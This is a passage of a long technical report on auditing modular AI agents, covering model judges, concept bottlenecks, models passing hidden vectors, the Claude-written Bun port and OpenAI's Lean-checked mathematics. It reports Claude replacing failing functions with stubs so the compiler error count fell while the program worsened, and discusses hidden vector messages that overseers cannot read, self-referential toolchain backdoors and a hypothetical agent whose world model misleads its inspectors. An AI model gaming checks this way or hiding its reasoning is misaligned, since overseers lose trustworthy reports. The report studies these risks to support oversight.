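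Accuracy also varies greatly with the subject. Iyengar used a 2025 dataset to analyse eight model judges' verdicts on answers to competition mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. These judges are older than GPT-5, and working through mathematics differs from checking a short plan step by step against written rules.

Adding judges does not necessarily help, because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge has a 70% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, a majority of nine independent verdicts accepts it about 90% of the time. In the mathematics data, moving from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. On a set of difficult science questions,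 however, nine verdicts reduced the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter.

A critic's error rate can also change when a developer replaces the model that writes the proposals, even if the critic stays the same. In Iyengar's analysis of a programming benchmark, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes, so its accepted programs can still be more reliable overall.

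Some tasks have no sound checker, and for these a model may be the only practical critic. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) warns that a judge that can't solve a task itself may not recognise a correct solution. The paper also reports problems with the reference answers in a trip-planning benchmark, which counted a travel day as a day spent in both places, so a sensible plan could disagree with them.

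Developers can also use a sound checker during preparation and leave it out of the finished agent. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 on finding a route between two rooms in a small grid. After five rounds of self-criticism, 51% of its routes were legal. Their method instead used a program to find the first illegal step in each of 60 practice attempts, and added corrections for these steps to the prompt. With these corrections, 89% of routes were legal. No checker runs after this preparation, so the agent can still follow the 11% of routes that break the rules.

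### When the language model plans as well as the planner

Kambhampati and colleagues based their case partly on how badly models planned. In their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be executed and reached the goal. That part of the argument is out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models and classical planners on 360 new tasks from eight domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

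When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. Its written reasoning showed that it often identified four of the domains from their structure alone, so some of this success may have come from familiarity with similar puzzles. But on the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had with the original names.

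The classical planners still used far less computing power, often solving a task in seconds on one processor core. But if computing power is not a concern, a developer can no longer justify adding a separate planner simply by saying that language models can't plan.

A separate checker is useful even if models are good at planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. When a classical planner fails, it returns no plan, but a language model can return an invalid plan that looks just like its valid ones. The researchers therefore ran every model-written plan through VAL.

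GPT-5's self-check results don't show that it could replace VAL here, because they came from PlanBench, whose Blocks World problems have at most five blocks, while the new tasks had up to 477. GPT-5's longest valid plan, for the lift-scheduling domain, had 1,729 steps. Few people would check that many steps by eye, but a validator can check them by replaying the plan once, without any information about how GPT-5 chose them.

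## Components trained together: neural module networks and LeCun's architecture

In the agents described so far, the components exchanged goals, programs and plans written in languages with fixed meanings. A developer can instead connect several neural networks and train them together to improve the final answer. If training rewards only that answer, a network may end up doing a different job from the one it is labeled with in the architecture diagram.

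### Neural module networks

A neural module network answers a question by running a short program whose functions are small neural networks, called modules. A parser turns the question into the program. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

Here `find[dogs]` should select every dog in a picture, and `filter[black]` should keep only the black ones. If the two counts match, the sentence is true. The program explains the answer only if the modules do what their names suggest, though it reads like an explanation either way.

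*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether modules do what they are meant to do. It used NLVR2, a dataset in which a model sees two images and judges whether a sentence about them is true. An object detector first proposes boxes around things in the images, and most modules then give each box a probability of belonging to their output. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module ought to select. The researchers also supplied the correct programs, so the parser could not cause errors.

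They scored the modules by F1, which combines the share of selected boxes that were right with the share of right boxes that the module selected. A perfect score is 1, but the highest possible average here was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

The basic network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a comparable network without modules (71.7%). Its modules scored 0.11. In one example, `find[dogs]` missed one of the dogs because `find` was doing part of the filtering meant for `filter`, but the network still gave the right answer.

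One cause was the design of `count`, which received the visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities from the earlier modules. Suppose there are three dogs and `find` gives each a probability of only 0.1. A `count` module that receives the dogs' visual features may still learn to answer 3, and training then does little to correct `find`. If `count` can only add up the probabilities, it answers 0.3, and training has to improve `find` to get the answer right.

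Another cause was that language models represent each word partly by its context. In "red car", the vector for "car" also reflects the word "red", so `find[car]` can learn to find red cars, making `filter[red]` redundant. Subramanian and colleagues hid the other words from each module to prevent this. They also trained `find` and `filter` beforehand on images with labelled objects. The table shows the effect of each change.

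| Version | Sentences judged correctly | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| `count` sees visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with labelled objects instead | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most faithful version lost 2.5 points of accuracy, and its modules still scored far below 0.89. Part of the shortfall came from rare objects, where `find` did poorly. It averaged 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins.

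In a second experiment, on DROP, a dataset of questions about text passages, the researchers gave the modules for finding numbers and dates approximations of the correct outputs as extra supervision during training. The average error of all modules fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. In networks trained without example programs, including a shortcut module that went straight from the passage to the answer raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but also raised the module error from 6.9 to 9.5.

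Faithful modules sometimes helped networks answer new kinds of question. When Subramanian and colleagues trained a network on DROP questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums, module supervision raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. On NLVR2, however, the least faithful network tended to generalise best, so a developer choosing by test scores alone would have picked the network whose program explained the least.

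### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is, by design, trained with labels for its intermediate values. It predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then uses those predictions to identify the species. A person can read the concepts, correct a wrong one and see whether the answer changes.

Developers can train the two halves separately or together. Joint training minimises

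*λL*_concept + *L*_answer,

where the two losses measure errors in the concepts and in the answer, and *λ* sets how much the concepts matter. With *λ* = 0, the model is an ordinary end-to-end system.

The weakness is that each concept's value is usually a probability, which can carry more information than yes or no. Suppose the household robot predicts the concept "dirty" and then decides whether a mug should go in the dishwasher, but "hand-painted" is not on its list of concepts. During training, the first network learns to output 0.95 for dirty plain mugs and 0.85 for dirty hand-painted ones. Both values correctly count as "dirty", so concept accuracy is perfect, but the second network can exclude the hand-painted mugs by loading only those above 0.9. The owner sees the robot leave out a mug that it has correctly identified as dirty. If she changes the 0.85 to 1 to confirm that the mug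 is dirty, the robot loads it and the paint is ruined.

Researchers call this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) measures it on an artificial dataset called AmbiguousBlobs. Models that passed on probabilities were right 99.5% of the time, while models that passed on only yes or no were right 48.6% of the time. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), probabilities for the concepts "4" and "5" helped predict whether a digit was odd or even, although the dataset contained no 4s or 5s.

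In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define a concept as leaking if its predicted value carries more information about the answer than its true value does. In one of their examples, the answer is yes if concept 1 or concept 2 is true. If each is true half the time, independently of the other, the true value of concept 1 carries 0.31 bits of information about the answer. The answer contains 0.81 bits, so the predicted value could leak up to 0.5 bits. When the researchers reduced *λ* to 0.01, the predicted values of concept 1 were distributed more like the answer than like the concept's true values.

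A low leakage score does not prove that the concepts explain the answer. Of the four architectures scored in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), only ECBM has almost no leakage, and it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage using the concepts that should be least relevant to the answer. It trains one simple classifier to predict the answer from their true values and another to predict it from their predicted values. If the second does better, the predicted values contain extra information, as when a value for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team.

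The most direct remedy for leakage is to round each concept to yes or no and train the two halves separately, so that errors in the answer never influence the concepts. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition. Rounding alone may not be enough, since *Promises and Pitfalls* warns that leakage may occur with rounded or unrounded concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead restricts which concepts can influence one another and the answer, and reports less leakage as a result.

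In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that researchers should not try to eliminate leakage altogether, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice. A model with no concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless that information gets through some other way. The paper proposes training models to answer correctly even after a person has set every concept to its true value. With this training, the robot should still refuse the painted mug after the owner confirms that it is dirty. That makes corrections safer, but the reason for the refusal still doesn't appear among the concepts. Adding "hand-painted" to the list would fix that, if someone thought of it before the robot encountered the mug.

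### LeCun's architecture

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a complete agent built from components like these. Perception estimates the current state of the world. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module gives each state a number for how bad it is. The actor then searches for the actions that minimise the total,

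*C*(*s*_1) + *C*(*s*_2) + … + *C*(*s*_*T*), where *s*_(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*_*t*, *a*_*t*).

As before, *f* is the world model and *a*_*t* is an action. A fifth component, the configurator, adjusts the other four to suit the task.

Ivan Vendrov argued in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* that this design would make interpretability much easier. The agent plans explicitly, so people who could decode the states in its world model could see what it expected to happen and block any plan that led to a catastrophe. Decoding those states is hard because the world model predicts high-level features of the future instead of a full picture of it. Vendrov's argument depends on researchers being able to work out what the model's vectors mean, which seems doable to him.

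He also asked how separate the components would stay, especially if developers trained the agent end to end. The world model or the configurator might then learn an implicit policy, influencing which actions the agent chose in ways that go beyond its intended function. LeCun's paper does not explicitly say that he would train all the components together. But Vendrov pointed out that the configurator has to learn to adjust the other components, so he expected at least one phase of co-adaptation, in which the components adjust to one another's behaviour.

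Suppose the household robot's cost module has no term for ruined paint, but its developers also train the whole agent to reduce owners' complaints. This training could lead the world model to predict, falsely, that the dishwasher door will jam whenever a hand-painted mug is inside. The actor would then avoid loading the mug, and the owner would have no ruined paint to complain about. Someone who decoded the plan perfectly would conclude that the robot left the mug out to keep the door from jamming, rather than to protect the paint.

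A reader of Vendrov's post doubted how much anyone gains from "slicing the model up into chunks". If developers train the pieces separately, people can reason about each one from how it was trained, and in the best case the part labelled "world model" does model the world. In a worse case, training turns a piece into a planner with its own objective. Another reader objected that the agent would still be a pile of vectors, as hard to understand as any current network.

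Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied that he was moderately optimistic the world model could remain "just" a world model. He argued that designers can tailor its data structure and learning algorithm quite narrowly to prediction, and do the same for the part that estimates value.

The experiments on module networks give this reply some support. `find` got better at finding things when the researchers restricted what `count` could see and trained `find` on labelled objects. A world model would get even more direct training, since each new observation can show whether the last prediction was right. But the same experiments suggest that narrow design is only a partial remedy and may require developers to give up some performance. Training on new observations also wouldn't correct the false prediction about the dishwasher door, because the robot never loads a painted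 mug and so never sees the door close.

LeCun wants the cost module to be hard-wired and closed to learning, but parts of it could still be opaque. A cost for a low battery could be one line of code. But he also suggests costs that respond to joy or pain in nearby people, and no one knows how to write a short program that recognises joy in a video. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes guesses that developers might train a network on video frames labelled by people, freeze its weights and put it inside the cost module. The module would never change, as LeCun requires, but the network would be as opaque as any other trained network. Byrnes adds that the agent would seek out whatever the network scored well, including things it scored well by mistake, such as a film with odd textures that happened to get an extremely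 high score.

### Language models that exchange vectors

Agents built from language models have so far had an advantage over LeCun's design because their components exchange text, but some researchers now want to remove the text.

As a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a vector that often has thousands of numbers. The model also stores vectors from earlier words in a key-value cache, which it uses to generate later ones. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, surveys 18 methods for sending such vectors from one model to another. Liu notes that a word or word part carries at most about 15 to 17 bits of information, while a hidden state has room for over 40,000, though this second figure is a capacity and doesn't measure how much useful information the state holds.

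*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called LatentMAS. In one version, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner reads the question, feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, typically 40 to 80 times, and then passes its key-value cache to the critic. The critic and refiner do the same, and only the solver produces text.

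LatentMAS was about four times faster than agents that exchanged text and produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens. Accuracy improved on average by 2.8% in this arrangement and by 4.6% in one where several specialists reported to a summariser. The paper's headline figure of 14.6% is relative to a single model. Most of the benefit over text was therefore in speed and cost, which may be enough reason for a company to adopt it.

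*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to act on hidden states from another. On familiar household tasks in ALFWorld, the model succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 64.3% when it received the same plan as text. A model trained throughout on written plans reached 67.1%, and it scored higher than the hidden-state model on a mathematics benchmark, 38.4% to 36.9%. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes on hidden states without extra training, and it came first or tied for first in 22 of 26 comparisons.

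### What the receiving model uses

If the planner sends the solver a message in English, a person can at least read it to see whether it concerns the right problem, but even this check takes an experiment when the message consists of vectors. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran LatentMAS with two sizes of the Qwen3 model and replaced the message to the solver with one the system had produced for a different problem. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to sending no message. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

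| Model and benchmark | Right message | Message for another problem | Due to the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, more than half of the improvement remained when the solver received a message about the wrong problem. Much of the benefit therefore did not depend on the content of the refiner's work, even though an architecture diagram would show the refiner passing that work to the solver. The samples were small, with 40 to 100 problems per row, and the effects of content for the 8B model could be due to chance.

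Message content mattered more in the system by Du and colleagues than in LatentMAS. When they swapped in a message from another task, success on the ALFWorld tasks fell from 70.5% to 61.4%, slightly below the 62.1% achieved with no message. The difference between the systems is probably because Du and colleagues trained the receiving model to respond differently to matching and mismatched messages, whereas LatentMAS uses no extra training.

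Swapping messages reveals whether their content matters, but doesn't reveal what the content is. Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" in which each agent, while producing its vectors, also writes a text response from the same context. They checked 100 of these texts on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong. They conclude that the text is a reliable probe of the hidden reasoning.

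This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text is the same model's second attempt at the problem, not a translation of the vectors. The model will tend to get easy problems right and hard ones wrong in both forms, so the two would often agree even if the vectors contained a different line of reasoning. A better test would be to change the vectors and check whether the text changed to match. But in debug mode the agent writes its text alongside its vectors, so altering the message on its way to the next agent would not change the text.

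Other researchers have tried to decode the vectors themselves, though in single models that reason without words rather than in messages between agents. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes several attempts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered some of the intermediate steps in mathematical problems. Ramjee used the vectors of a deliberately corrupted model to detect bad reasoning, even when the model's output looked fine. Wei and colleagues trained a decoder together with the model, using a written reasoning step as the target for each vector. A decoder like this could once again give the owner of a modular agent something to read, but it would be another component trained alongside the others. Someone would have to check its sentences against the vectors, much as Subramanian and colleagues checked `find` against boxes drawn by hand.

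## Auditing a generated program or proof: the Bun port and OpenAI's mathematics papers

A person can check a program or a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, whereas finding out what a vector passed between networks meant requires studying the networks. Two projects from 2026 show how far such checking can go. In one, copies of Claude translated a large program from one programming language to another. In the other, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote hundreds of mathematics papers.

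### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code to Rust in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't neutral, although he lists what went wrong.

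Sumner ran about 50 workflows. In a typical one, one copy of Claude wrote or fixed code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. They translated the code file by file, then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then fixed failing tests until the whole test suite passed on six platforms.

The port added just over a million lines. Sumner would have had to read about 190 lines a minute, eight hours a day, to read them all in those 11 days. He read a lot of the code alongside the Zig original and checked whether the reviewing copies of Claude were catching discrepancies. When he found a fault, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it and let Claude redo the work.

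Sumner had to watch because the error count could fall while the program got worse. This happened when he asked for every part of the program to compile, and Claude replaced functions that didn't compile with stubs, which the compiler accepts even though they leave out the real work. Sumner says this stopped a few hours after he edited the prompt.

### What a test suite establishes about a port

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Debian Linux, 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and before merging the port he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

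A passing test shows only that the program gives the expected result for one input in one build. The replay checks on the ARC-AGI-3 programs had the same limit, since they didn't cover moves that no agent had tried. With a port, though, the old version still exists, so a developer who is unsure about an input can run both versions and compare the results.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in Zig and broke in Rust, and says the team has fixed them all. One came from a line like this:

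```
// Zig
assert(try insertStale(file) == index);

// Rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file)? == index);
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates its argument. Rust removes `debug_assert!` from release builds together with its contents, which here included the call that added a file to a list. As a result, only the release build failed. A reviewer comparing the files side by side could easily miss this because the two lines look equivalent.

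Another regression was easier to see in the code than in the tests. The Zig version stored long filenames in blocks of at least 2,048, but Claude used 64, with a comment saying the number was a placeholder until a later phase. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded but evidently no test did.

According to Sumner, the first Rust release of Bun fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig release, so even a test suite with over a million checks can miss many bugs.

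The Rust compiler checks a narrow property, such as that the program never uses memory after releasing it, but it checks this for every possible input. The guarantee doesn't cover blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers take over responsibility, often because the code calls a C or C++ library. These blocks contain about 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines. A copy of Claude reviewing the port caught an error in code that had compiled, where Rust would have released memory that a C library was still using and the library would then have released it again.

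### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. It treats a theorem's statement as a type, like "whole number" or "list of names" in other languages, and a proof as an expression of that type.

Suppose a library contains a theorem that takes a proof that *n* is even and returns a proof that *n*² is even. Given a proof that 6 is even, it returns a proof that 36 is even. It doesn't accept a proof that 7 is odd, because the types don't match. A long proof consists of many such steps nested inside one another. A small program called the kernel checks that every piece has exactly the type the next one needs.

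The kernel checks only the finished expression, so its result does not depend on how anyone found the proof, even if a model guessed it or tried a thousand dead ends first. Unless the kernel has a bug, it is a sound critic in the same sense as VAL, the plan validator.

Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and accepts the file with a warning. This is the mathematical equivalent of Claude's stubs. When OpenAI published ten earlier results with Lean proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no `sorry`. That is reassuring, but an author can also assume a missing step by declaring it as an axiom. A careful reader will therefore have Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on.

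A proof without gaps can still prove the wrong thing. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is an attempt to state it in Lean:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ (p ∣ d)

theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) (even : n % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n
```

The definition is meant to make *p* prime if no number *d* between 1 and *p* divides *p*. But `p ∣ d` means that *p* divides *d*, and a number never divides a smaller positive one. Under this definition every number above 1 is prime, including 9. The proof is then trivial, since any even number above 2 is 2 plus a number above 1. The kernel would accept the proof, and it could be misreported as a model's proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

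The correct condition is `¬ (d ∣ p)`. Like the planner that was given the upside-down tower, the kernel can't catch the mistake, because it never receives the English sentence.

A person still has to read the statement and every definition it uses. This is far less work than reading the proof. Here they total four lines, and would even if the proof ran to 100,000 lines. Definitions from Lean's shared library are fairly safe because many people have used them, but any that the model wrote for the proof need close attention, which takes an expert when the theorem is about the motion of fluids.

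### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, with an announcement called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an AI model about 4,000 problems, and that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the main results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

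OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a Scientific American report that credits outside experts.

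A proof checker catches sign errors that a tired reader would overlook. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that have no Lean version.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a correct solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

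If Hansen is right, the theorem is still proved, but the certificate doesn't cover the paper. A mathematician who reads the paper to learn the method is studying an argument that no machine has checked. The kernel can't detect the mismatch between the paper and the formal proof, because it checks only the formal proof.

Outsiders have even less to examine for OpenAI's late-October claim about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof from the public while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so nobody else can audit it.

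A reader can check a proof without the model but can't tell from the proof how many attempts it took, so claims about the model need different evidence. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the results.

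| | Bun port | October manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by a program | Memory safety outside `unsafe` blocks; behaviour covered by the tests | About 42% of the main results, by Lean |
| Read by people | Part of the code, by Sumner | Some manuscripts, by outside mathematicians |
| Errors found afterwards | 19 known regressions by July | 3 withdrawn and 14 revised within a day |
| Left to trust | Untested behaviour, `unsafe` code | Unformalised proofs, and the match between each paper and its Lean version |

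### When checking the artifact is enough

An audit of the artifact is sufficient, whatever happened inside the model that wrote it, if four conditions hold:

1. The artifact alone fixes the behaviour that matters.
2. There is a specification of that behaviour, and a person has checked that it matches what people want.
3. The artifact is small enough for a person to read in full, or a program can check all of it against the specification.
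4. Nobody regenerates the artifact after the audit.

A Lean theorem meets all four conditions once an expert has read its statement and definitions, but few of the other artifacts in this report do. Eureka's reward programs fail the first condition because the trained policy determines what the robot does. Some of the Planetarium files fail the second because they described the wrong problem, even though a planner could solve them.

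Bun only partly meets the conditions. Its source code determines its behaviour, given a trustworthy compiler and libraries. Its specification is the tests and the old Zig code, which people wrote or at least maintained, although the old code includes bugs. Bun clearly fails the third condition, since nobody has read the whole port and no program can check all of it. The team has partly made up for this since the merge by running 11 rounds of automated security review and feeding Bun's parsers generated inputs about 100 billion times, which led to around 15 fixes.

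None of this makes the port a mistake, because engineers rewriting half a million lines by hand would have introduced regressions too, and nobody could have proved their version correct. But anyone who relies on Bun today is relying partly on Claude not having made mistakes in code that the tests didn't cover and nobody read.

### Code written fresh for each request

Many agents break the fourth condition every time they run. Suppose the household robot's language model writes a new Python program for every instruction. On Monday an engineer reads the program for loading mugs and finds no fault. On Tuesday the owner asks for the wine glasses, and the robot runs a program that nobody has read. Even repeating Monday's instruction could produce code of very different quality, as happened with the reward programs for DoorKey.

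The developer can save the audited program and reuse it, which restores the fourth condition but gives up the flexibility that made the design attractive. Or the robot can automatically check each new program before using it. This method is only as reliable as the check, and most household tasks have no equivalent of Lean.

What remains is to review a sample of past programs and hope that future ones are similar. Statistics can say how much this is worth. If a proportion *p* of programs are faulty, the chance that *n* independent reviews find no fault is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

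(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call the approximation the **rule of three**. After 300 clean reviews, the bound is about 1%, which still allows one faulty program every two days if the robot writes 50 a day. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the engineer would have to review about 30,000 programs without finding a fault.

A small sample puts only a weak limit on the fault rate. Before translating all 1,448 files, Sumner tried the process on three. Even if all three had been perfect, the exact formula would have given an upper bound of 63% on the fault rate. He sensibly used the trial to debug the process, and kept reviewers on every file afterwards.

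The rule also assumes that the reviewed programs are a random sample of the same population as the future ones, and that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer notices only half of the faults, the bound after 300 clean reviews doubles to about 2%. If the developer switches to a new model, or the owner starts making new kinds of request, the old reviews come from a different population and the bound no longer applies. The bound also fails if the model writes faulty code only in rare circumstances that the sample missed, whether because of a gap in its training or because someone planted the fault.

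OpenAI's manuscripts are a selection from the model's work on about 4,000 problems, so even if they were all correct, readers could infer little about the quality of its typical answer. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

### What the tool chain can add

An audit of source code has another weakness, because computers run the compiler's output, not the source code itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the danger in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

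Thompson described changing a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source. The source code of both the compiler and the login program was now clean, but every new compiler still contained both changes, and every login program it compiled accepted the password.

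A similar loop exists around Bun, because Claude Code, whose workflows wrote the port, runs on Bun. Sumner says Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison found support for this in his own installation, which contained the version number of a Bun release that was not yet out. Claude Code therefore helps write Bun while running on code it wrote earlier. There is no sign that anyone has abused this, but reading Bun's source could not rule it out.

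Thompson's trick has a known countermeasure. In 2009 David A. Wheeler showed that one can compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. The same idea works for proofs: people have written independent checkers for Lean, so a mathematician who distrusts one kernel can run the proof through another. Cross-checking is much easier for a kernel than for a coding agent, because a kernel is small and gives the same answer every time.

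### How much people can read

The first three conditions all take someone's time. Even for a Lean proof, an expert has to read the statement. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, was overwhelmed just going through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

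Software companies have had the same problem for longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The paper measures output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI.

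The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the starting shares also held in early 2025, the number that received a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were probably reviewing more code than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

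He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues acknowledge that both measures miss defects that surface slowly. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may see smaller effects.

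*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at a larger set of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of those with no trace of AI, and this share hardly changed. For the most heavily automated contributors, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. This may mean they paid less attention, although cleaner or wordier code would have the same effect.

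He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer, and to keep track of the code that people have stopped reading. The four conditions suggest where to spend the remaining review time. Work on a theorem's definitions, or on a missing test for a million filenames, stays useful longer than reading generated code, because every later version of the proof or program has to meet those definitions or pass that test, while the model may rewrite the code.

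## Agents that choose their own next step: diagrams compared with run records

In the Bun port, Sumner's workflows fixed the order in which copies of Claude worked. In many other agents, the model chooses each next step based on everything that has happened so far.

Anthropic's essay *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the order of the steps, even if language models carry some of them out. In an agent, the model chooses its own steps and tools. Since "agent" usually covers both designs, "agent loop" is a clearer name for the second.

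Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, write the loop as

*s*_(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*_*t*, model, tools).

Here the state *s*_*t* is all the information available to the agent at step *t*, including the instruction, its earlier messages and the results of its tools. The program passes this state to the model, the model picks a tool, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the state. This repeats until the model outputs a signal that the task is finished or the program reaches a step limit.

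### Eight paths or a billion billion

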